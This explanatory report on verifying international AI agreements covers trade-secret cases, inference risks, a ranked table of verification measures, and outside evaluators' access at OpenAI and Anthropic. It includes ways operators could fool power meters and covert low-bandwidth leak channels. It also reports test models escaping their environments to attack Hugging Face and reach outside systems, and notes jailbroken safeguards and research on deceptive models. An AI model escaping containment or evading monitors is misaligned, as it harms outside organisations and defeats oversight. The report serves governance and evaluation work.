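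Ding meanwhile founded Zhisuan, a company in China, to build AI training systems. One Zhisuan document said the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to the indictment quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

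At the trial, the two sides disagreed about what the documents were worth. Prosecutors said that Google had taken more than a decade to develop the technology. Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, replied that Google had already published much of it in patents, and that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had invested. She compared each document to one piece of a complicated puzzle. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that, on sentencing, the defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss.

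Krsulich's argument is somewhat persuasive when the recipient is a start-up without a large cluster. Ding's lawyers have since described Zhisuan as defunct, so the case is poor evidence of what a capable rival could do with the documents. The argument is much weaker for the states likely to negotiate an AI treaty, because they already have large clusters and experienced engineers and may be missing only a few pieces.

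The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to about a year in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution.

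The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

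Google had the kind of safeguards an audited developer would rely on. The Justice Department's indictment mentions guards, badges, escorts for visitors and a system that logged certain data transfers. Prosecutors said that Ding got around the monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into a notes application on his work laptop and exporting them. Google began to act only after he gave a public talk in China about reproducing its platform, roughly a year and a half after the copying began. Ding also left files behind as evidence, which an inspector who remembered a method would not.

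### Hiring and querying

Know-how that employees take to a competitor can be hard to protect in court, as one civil case shows. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for xAI's chatbot, Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

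xAI tried again, focusing on an engineer named Xuechen Li who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too and barred xAI from amending it. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed trade secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI had induced him to misappropriate them, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises part of her reasoning: asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

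The ruling concerned whether xAI had alleged enough, so it does not free anyone to use a remembered secret. It does suggest that a developer who cannot point to a copied file would have a difficult case. The case would be even harder if the person who remembered the method worked for a foreign government.

Competitors can also learn from a model without meeting anyone who built it. In a technique called distillation, a company sends a model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost, but the answers do not include the original's weights, code or data mixture. American developers have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. Researchers have also used ordinary queries to recover one layer of some commercial models and a measure of their size. The providers then restricted the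 outputs that had made this possible.

An auditor who can only question a released model learns little that a paying customer could not. The risk of exposing secrets rises if the auditor gets the model before its release, or a version without the filters that limit its answers. The developer can cap the number of questions, which makes distillation (training another model on the answers) harder but also makes safety testing less thorough.

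### What harmless reports add up to

Daley is more concerned with what a rival could infer from attestations, signed statements from hardware about what it ran, even when they contain no obvious secret. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare large training runs in advance, and a jointly run technical body checks the records. The agreement gives each country warning of what the other is doing without requiring either to stop.

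A series of such reports could show how often a laboratory runs its experiments. Gaps caused by breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with power data, satellite images, job advertisements, publications and movements of equipment to estimate when the next model will appear or how much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis.

In the hypothetical run, a rival might work out the speed of the chips from satellite images, the power each chip uses and one reported total. Images of the cooling plant and power lines suggest that the site uses about 140 megawatts. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site has about 100,000 of them. Suppose the monitoring device reports the exact total of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. Dividing that total by the number of chips and the number of seconds gives about 10¹⁵ operations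 a second for each chip, the figure the operator would have blacked out of its logs. If the device reported only that the run was under the cap, the rival would have to divide the cap instead, and would learn only that the speed was below about 1.3 × 10¹⁵.

If the device reported only during training runs, even a pass-or-fail result would reveal when a run took place. Developers could hide the dates by having it report every month, whether or not a run was under way. That would work for a cap, but not for the agreement in Daley's example, which requires each side to announce a large run before it starts.

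Daley argues that these fears reinforce themselves. A state that worries about what others can infer restricts the data it provides. With less data, the other side is less sure that the state is complying. Officials and legislators whose consent the agreement needs then cite the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which revives the original worry. Better AI does not clearly help, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at drawing other conclusions from the same data. The inspected state must also consider what future software might find in records the inspector has kept.

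The dispute over digital cameras under the Open Skies Treaty followed much the same course, because the resolution limit stayed the same while the software for searching the pictures improved. The loop does not have to end in failure, though. New START's inspectors accepted covered warheads and did not keep demanding to see underneath, because counting the covered objects was enough to check compliance. The loop is more dangerous when limited data leave real doubt about compliance, as they would if a developer disclosed chip-hours but nothing about speed. Daley supports his argument with reasoning and historical parallels, but it remains untested because nobody has yet run an AI monitoring agreement.

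### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley's main remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability, which means that the answer to the compliance question must be separable from all other information, both technically and in the way the inspecting body works. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not have seen are not enough. The inspected party must be able to check what the monitoring system collected, what the inspectors kept and whom they told. Before installation, the technical body should state what the system could reveal beyond the answer, and test how much leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data.

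The records of the hypothetical run differ a good deal in how easily an auditor can check them without learning the developer's secrets. A device can report the total number of operations without revealing the two factors behind it, which are part of the configuration. The first point of the loss curve can also be disclosed separately, and a fingerprint can stand in for the final weights. Code is harder to check this way. If the auditor suspects that someone wrote it to fool a re-run, no single number will settle the matter, and a person who reads it to find the trick will also see the developer's methods. Data rules fall somewhere in between, since software could search for forbidden material but would need a precise definition of it.

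Daley does not claim that the requirement can be met in full, and no design can control what an intelligence agency infers from its own sources. He cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but writes that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of frontier computing could do this against a hostile state.

He would also require anyone who claims that a cheat could slip past the system to support the claim in trials with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication. Demands for more access would then have to rest on tested evidence, not on imagined evasions. The weak point is the panel that would judge the sensitive tests, because its findings would reassure nobody unless both sides trusted its members.

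Daley suggests that agencies, laboratories and chip makers begin joint trials before governments take fixed positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for a programme that long, so he proposes short cycles that the parties can revise.

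### Secrets that may already be leaking

This may overstate the harm, because leading developers already lose know-how without inspections. Eight people left xAI for OpenAI at about the same time, and companies publish papers, file patents, and sell access to their models. If a competitor would learn a method within three months anyway, an audit that exposes it shortens the developer's lead by at most three months. A rival that starts no large training run in that time would save nothing by learning the method early.

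This argument is good for most individual methods but weaker for an audit of a whole run. An employee who changes jobs usually knows one part of the work well, whereas the auditor would see the settings, the data proportions and the record of failures together. An audit might also inform a foreign government, whereas people who leave one American laboratory often join another, though Ding's case shows that know-how can travel further. The companies with the best security have the most to lose from an audit because less of their know-how has already spread.

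How much these leaks matter also depends on how long a technical lead lasts. If leads are short, most methods lose their value quickly and an audit does limited damage. But if a government believes that the first country to reach some capability will keep its advantage for good, even a few months matter, and it will not let a rival's inspectors see more just because secrets leak anyway. Daley thinks states will accept mutual warning only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

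When a developer has only a short lead over its competitors, delaying disclosure is an easy way to protect its secrets. The developer could report total compute during the run and hold back the configuration and loss curves for a year, by which time competitors would probably have found or surpassed most of the methods these records reveal. It would still need to report total compute during the run because, as Daley points out, a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no warning.

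## AI verification measures ranked by how much they expose

An inspectorate can learn about a training run without anyone reading the developer's files. Three surveys cover most of the methods. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten and group them by whose cooperation each one needs. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* matches measures to three goals: locating AI chips, ruling out a large training run, and confirming that a safety test used the right model.

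None of the three ranks the measures by how much they expose, so the order in the table is a judgement. It assumes a cap on the size of training runs and takes the developer's point of view. The measures at the top should reveal the least to the inspecting side when their usual safeguards work. The fourth column gives the worst leak if those safeguards fail.

| Measure | Who sees what | Claim it can support | Worst leak | How far filtering helps |
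|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power-grid observation | A rival's analysts see buildings, cooling plant and electricity use | A large data centre exists at this place | A target list and the pace of construction | Hardly at all, because the host does not control the view |
| Chip counts and sales records | Inspectors and customs officers see how many chips there are, and where | The declared chips are present, or are too few for a forbidden run | A map of the country's computing power | Somewhat, by giving totals and rough locations |
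| Power meters and other analog sensors | A device records electricity use over time | The declared work roughly accounts for the energy | Dates, length and breakdowns of runs | A great deal, if the device reports only a match |
| Attestation by chips | The inspector's computer receives a signed statement | An approved program ran on this chip | Code and data, if someone breaks the chip's security | A great deal, if both sides trust the chip |
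| Network taps | A device reads the traffic on cables and keeps fingerprints of it | Work declared later matches traffic recorded earlier | Customers' data and, on cables between chips, the model itself | A great deal, if only fingerprints leave |
| Partial re-running | A sealed facility receives code, data and checkpoints | The declared work produces the declared result | A nearly finished model and its recipe | A great deal, but everything depends on the facility |
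| Interviews and whistleblowers | An official hears what employees know | Staff know of no hidden run or false record | Know-how, and secrets outside the treaty | Little, because nobody can filter a memory |
| Code review | An expert reads the program and its settings | The code does what the developer declared | The developer's methods | Partly, if software reads the code and gives only a verdict |
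| Direct access to weights | A tester holds or controls the model file | The model has, or lacks, a given ability | A complete working copy | Well, if the file never leaves a controlled site |

Taps and re-running rank in the middle on the assumption that their safeguards work, but the equipment this requires is not ready. If the safeguards failed, both would rank at the bottom beside the weights, because both handle the developer's own files. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress.

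### From the sky and the customs house

Satellites expose little that the host could otherwise have kept secret. Infrared images can show a data centre's heat even when the building is disguised, though Wasil and colleagues note that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. They treat remote sensing as one of their main methods, whereas Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a supplement, not robust enough to form a layer of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because many small linked sites can increasingly act as one large site.

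Inspectors can count chips in person and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The inspector learns the chip's region but not its address. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and reply from somewhere else.

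Customs and financial records need no visit at all, but they miss chips that a country makes for itself.

### Meters on the power supply

An analog sensor measures a physical quantity, such as electrical power, and never reads the data the chips are processing. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate energy figure could give a fair estimate of a site's operations, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

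*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why it is difficult to infer the number of operations from power draw when the operator is trying to cheat. A meter shows only total power, which depends on the rate of operations, the energy each one takes, and the overhead of keeping the machines on. The operator controls the number formats, clock speeds and idle states that determine the energy per operation and the overhead. Suppose the inspector assumes that each operation takes one unit of energy, but the operator has secretly cut this to 0.9. The operator could then declare a run of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations and perform another 8.7 × 10²⁵ with the same total energy.

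The meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Baker and colleagues therefore pair the sensors, which check that nothing else used the machines, with re-running to check the declared work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside audits of AI companies, also calls this kind of accounting technically challenging and predicts that less demanding audits will have to take developers' claims about computing on trust.

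How much a meter exposes depends mostly on how often it reports. A reading every second would show when a training run started, when it crashed and how long the engineers took to restart it, while a monthly total would hide almost all of this. The IAEA and the operator of the French enrichment plant Georges Besse II settled on ten-minute readings of the plant's scales to limit what they would reveal.

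### Signed statements from chips

In attestation, a chip measures the software loaded onto it and signs the result with a key stored inside it. Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips would give the fullest view of what the chips do and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also see severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust.

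Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who need protection from other users' software on the same machine. A treaty inspector needs attestation that can resist a state that owns the chips and can open them in a government laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between the two as substantial but narrowing.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that would check whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, and report only yes or no, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). The same article attributes Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology partly to a 2025 dispute over Nvidia, which followed suggestions by American lawmakers that chips should be tracked and remotely disabled. A host may therefore accept what the chip reveals but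 still fear that a foreign maker could control it remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through such hardware.

### Fingerprints of the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data passing through, commonly 32 bytes long however much data it covers. An auditor can later challenge a fingerprint, and the operator must then send the original data to a facility that checks it without disclosing it. The operator cannot substitute different data, because the fingerprint would not match.

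How much a tap exposes depends on where it is placed. A tap at the edge of the cluster reads customers' questions and the model's answers. Baker and colleagues consider taps on the links between chips, which carry weight updates during training. These taps would give stronger evidence about what the cluster was doing, but would put much more at risk if the device failed.

Fingerprints also leak some information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes captured evidence that can identify each pass of data through a model, the hardware and the time. A long list of such entries would show how busy the operator was, even if nobody could read the content. An inspector who guessed a piece of traffic exactly could also confirm the guess by hashing it and looking for a match. Both leaks have fairly simple remedies, such as producing fingerprints at fixed intervals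 whether or not there is traffic for the first, and mixing in a random number that stays secret until a challenge for the second.

### Repeating the work

Partial re-running is hard to rank because it exposes the most material to the fewest people. An inspector outside the facility needs to be told only whether the results matched. A developer would rank re-running beside the power meter if it trusted the facility, but would otherwise refuse it as firmly as it would refuse to hand over the weights.

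A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the facility, since the developer could prove the claim on its own machines. Specialists disagree about whether this is practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the view of Yonadav Shavit, who proposed an early scheme for checking training runs, that such proofs are too inefficient at this scale and that a neutral cluster would work better. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue the opposite in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Cost will probably decide the question. On a $500 million run, a government might require a proof that added 5 percent, or $25 million, but a proof that doubled the bill would rarely be worth it.

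### People who know things

The three surveys disagree most about whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues list them with satellites under national technical means, because a government can reward informants abroad without the host's permission. Baker and colleagues group them with interviews and call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic, predicting that both whistleblower programmes and interviews will work.

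Whistleblowing can expose a great deal even though it needs no permission. An employee who reports a hidden run may also describe the training method, the customers and the security of the building. Baker and colleagues would limit this by keeping reports narrow in scope and out of public view. Interviews could use agreed questions, such as whether the employee knows of any run larger than the declared total. But an interviewer who doubts the answer will ask how the employee knows, and the employee will have to describe the systems to answer convincingly. Whistleblowing and interviews therefore rank as more exposing than re-running, though they are much easier to set up.

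### Letting software read the code

Code review would expose less, and move up the table, if no person had to read the code. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model runs inside a sealed part of a processor, reads the developer's files and answers the verifier's questions with true or false, and the hardware signs the answers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running a public list of tests on private source code. The resulting certificate contains the test results and fingerprints of the code and its build settings, so an inspector can check that the developer later used the same code.

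The first system told compliant code from non-compliant code in trials that included deliberately incorrect codebases. A treaty would need a harder test, because code that is merely wrong is easier to catch than code a state's programmers wrote to look compliant. A public list of tests makes the audit fair, but cheaters can also see from it what their code must pass.

Access to weights raises a different difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that some claims can only be tested on systems the developer does not intend to release. It recommends secure environments where auditors can run tests and probe a model's behaviour without being able to remove anything valuable. A developer could accept quite thorough testing on those terms.

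### Counting what leaves the building

One way to measure exposure is to limit and count the information that can leave. If a monitoring device may send one kilobyte a day, a one-terabyte set of model weights would take a billion days to get out, or about 2.7 million years. The limit holds even if the device contains hidden software, but only if every other way out is controlled, including radio signals, the power cable and anything visitors carry.

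The same limit does little to protect know-how. A training recipe that fits on one page is about three kilobytes of text, so it would leak in three days. Cutting the report to a single pass or fail each month is much safer, because leaking that page at one bit a month would take 2,000 years.

This comparison still understates the risk, because a few bits can be worth more than a page. A competitor that has narrowed a setting down to 1,000 candidates, and would pay $100,000 to test each one, would need about 500 trials on average and spend $50 million. Ten bits, less than two typed letters take up, are enough to identify the right candidate. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that when the sender and receiver can coordinate, they can use a tiny channel for the facts that matter most, so a limit on how much leaks does not set a matching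 limit on the harm.

Output limits are well suited to protecting model weights, which are valuable only to someone who has nearly all of them. A verification measure that meets such a limit could still expose methods, schedules or military facts.

### Testing what a rival can work out

The other way to measure exposure is by what an adversary can infer. An evaluator shows the adversary a report from one of two developers that differ only in the secret, and records how often the adversary correctly guesses which developer the report came from. If it is right half the time, which is no better than chance, the report has revealed nothing about that secret.

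Reporting a training run's exact compute total exposes more than reporting only that the run is under the cap. A rival that has estimated the number of chips from satellite images can use the total to calculate the chips' speed. A limit on the report's size in kilobytes would not prevent this, because the total takes up only a few bytes. A report of "under the cap" would be the same for any two developers that comply.

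*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) uses a similar test to measure whether AI assistants reveal private facts about their users. It shows two limits that would also apply to inspections. First, the test gives only a lower bound on leakage, so it can prove that a system leaks but not that it is safe. Second, a system tuned against only part of what the observer sees may still leak through the rest. A monitoring device, for example, might leak through the timing of its reports if its makers tested only the wording.

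The minimal disclosure research that Daley cites measured leakage in only six limited verification tasks. Its results may not extend to a whole inspection regime, partly because small leaks can add up over repeated reports. A rival who can guess a fixed secret correctly 55 percent of the time from one report has learned very little. But if the rival received a report every day for a year, each independently as informative as the first, the majority of the guesses would be right about 97 percent of the time. The repeated-query tests that Daley proposes could detect this. He adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own record reveals, but a government still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

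### A different rule, a different order

The ranking would change if the treaty limited something other than the size of training runs. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that training stays within limits from checking that chips are used only for inference, which means running permitted models for users. An inference-only rule would make the training code nearly irrelevant. But some of the checks proposed for it regenerate a sample of the model's answers, which belong to customers, so taps would be more sensitive than under a cap on training.

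An inference-only rule can also be verified by limiting how fast chips can send data out, which protects the host as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. A group that sends out 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs only 40 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending one full update to a model with two trillion weights, about four terabytes, would take more than three years, so the group could not usefully join a large training run. Even if the update were compressed a thousandfold, each step would take more than a day. The slow connection also makes the weights very hard to steal, and inspectors can confirm that the connection is slow by examining the hardware, without seeing any code.

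A rule that required safety tests would make some access to the model unavoidable, but the developer could keep most of its training records private.

### Company secrets and ministry secrets

The table ranks measures from a developer's point of view, and a defence ministry would order them differently. AI companies often announce the size of their clusters to attract investors and customers, so they lose little by disclosing a chip count. For a ministry, the number of chips at a classified site indicates how much intelligence or weapons work the site can support, and an enemy could use the address to target it. A ministry might reasonably rather let an inspector read a commercial developer's code than disclose how many chips its own laboratories have. It would also worry more than a company about power meters, since a sudden rise in power use might reveal preparations for a crisis.

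The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a scheme good enough for aggregate road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A treaty would have to satisfy companies and ministries in more than one country. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to conclude that the feasibility of mutual restraint depends on whichever rival finds transparency more burdensome. If one country's computing is mostly commercial and well publicised and the other's is mixed with military work, the second country's ranking of chip counts is the one that matters. RAND suggests reducing that rival's burden through technical help or shared monitoring platforms.

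### Inspectors in place of instruments

Many of the measures that better protect secrets are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. For example, inspectors can visit sites instead of relying on chips that report their own location. Power readings are unlikely to show reliably what a cluster is doing if the operator disguises its work, but the paper suggests they might if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record the power readings of known workloads.

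This substitution works for detection, but it can expose more secrets. In the power example, inspectors would use code review, the second most exposing measure in the table, to make up for the weaknesses of one of the least exposing. The host can check all the data a meter sends before it leaves the site, but it cannot check what an inspector remembers. Visits to count chips offer a much better trade-off, because inspectors learn the layout of the hall but little about how the developer trains its models.

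Inspectors admitted to read code until verification devices are ready would keep what they had learned after the devices arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developers could design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside existing chips and check their work, in less than two years. Harack and colleagues think that verification of data centres is possible within a few years, given serious effort. An agreement could limit this exposure by at first using visits only for tasks such as counting chips and checking cables, and by setting a date on which any deeper access ends.

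Governments could also reduce exposure by agreeing to broader limits. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer says he is not an expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools could later allow the centres to reopen. An inspector can confirm that a hall is switched off without seeing any code, data or weights, so the host keeps nearly all its secrets, though it loses the use of its machines.

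## How much access AI companies and governments have accepted so far

AI developers have already let non-profit groups, private companies and friendly governments see some of their code, training records and unfinished models. The developers did so voluntarily, mostly under contracts they helped to write.

### Questions for a finished model

In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes published their first joint test of a model, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested its biological, cyber and software skills before its release. The American institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered testing before and after release. Claude completed 90 percent of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36 percent of the apprentice-level ones. The institutes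 also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

Testers can learn all this from a model's answers, so such tests put few of the developer's secrets at risk. The British institute's participation is also the closest one state has come so far to examining another's AI before release, although the two countries are allies and the company had agreed.

A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model miss too much, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring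 and procedures, which a tester cannot judge by questioning the model.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 several models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, in which its Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A treaty that required more tests of dangerous abilities would create more chances for such accidents, so its inspectors would need to check the test environment as well as the results.

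OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own report on the attack was 37 pages long and the investigators' report was 91.

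According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the investigators had planned to stay two days. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. The gaps may not have been deliberate, but if the investigators had left after two days, they would have drawn conclusions from a partial record, possibly without knowing it.

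OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a treaty right to return would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

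According to The Decoder, METR later said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour. METR also wants to search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar behaviour occurred during training. Investigators with all this access would see much of what the developer learned while building the model.

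A second team was inside OpenAI that summer, testing how well the company monitored its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the computers it lent them stayed in the building.

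OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The full report described weaknesses that an attacker or a misbehaving agent could use. That was a good reason to keep it private, but the reason is weaker once the company has fixed them. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

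### From visitors to colleagues

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

The companies then had to decide how much the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time. Anthropic disputed part of this account, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

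Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic was to pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm that hopes to sell more services may protect its client's secrets carefully, but it also has a motive to soften its findings.

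On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms are as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and Apollo's come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

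| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Code, data, training results and unfinished models relevant to agreed claims |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
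| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence |
| Remedy | METR can publicly challenge a redaction | Apollo can explain how limits affected its work |

Apollo's team will have roughly 500 working days inside OpenAI, whereas the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18.

Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because METR may also work for other developers. It says it will generally try to share architecture, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. METR's team works under binding agreements and separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. These rules limit what people can pass on, though less reliably than a network limit restricts the movement of files.

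Even this access might not be enough to check a cap on training compute. Anthropic withholds the model's architecture, which probably includes its size, and an auditor needs the size to estimate how many operations a training run used. METR is instead assessing risk, for which the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards matter more.

Anthropic bases an evaluator's access on its experience working with them. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access after the review. Baker recommended the same gradual approach for treaties.

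### A published finding without its evidence

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing that disagreement, which is some evidence that its promise not to veto publication was real.

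According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not see most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

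METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. When evidence is ambiguous, outsiders who can't see it have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish reasoned conclusions. A rival government would have to rely on those conclusions too, and would have less reason than the public to trust an American non-profit.

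### Approved employees and no Slack

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

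Those records are among the most revealing a developer has, but most of the criticism was about access to employees and their conversations. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's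 pledge.

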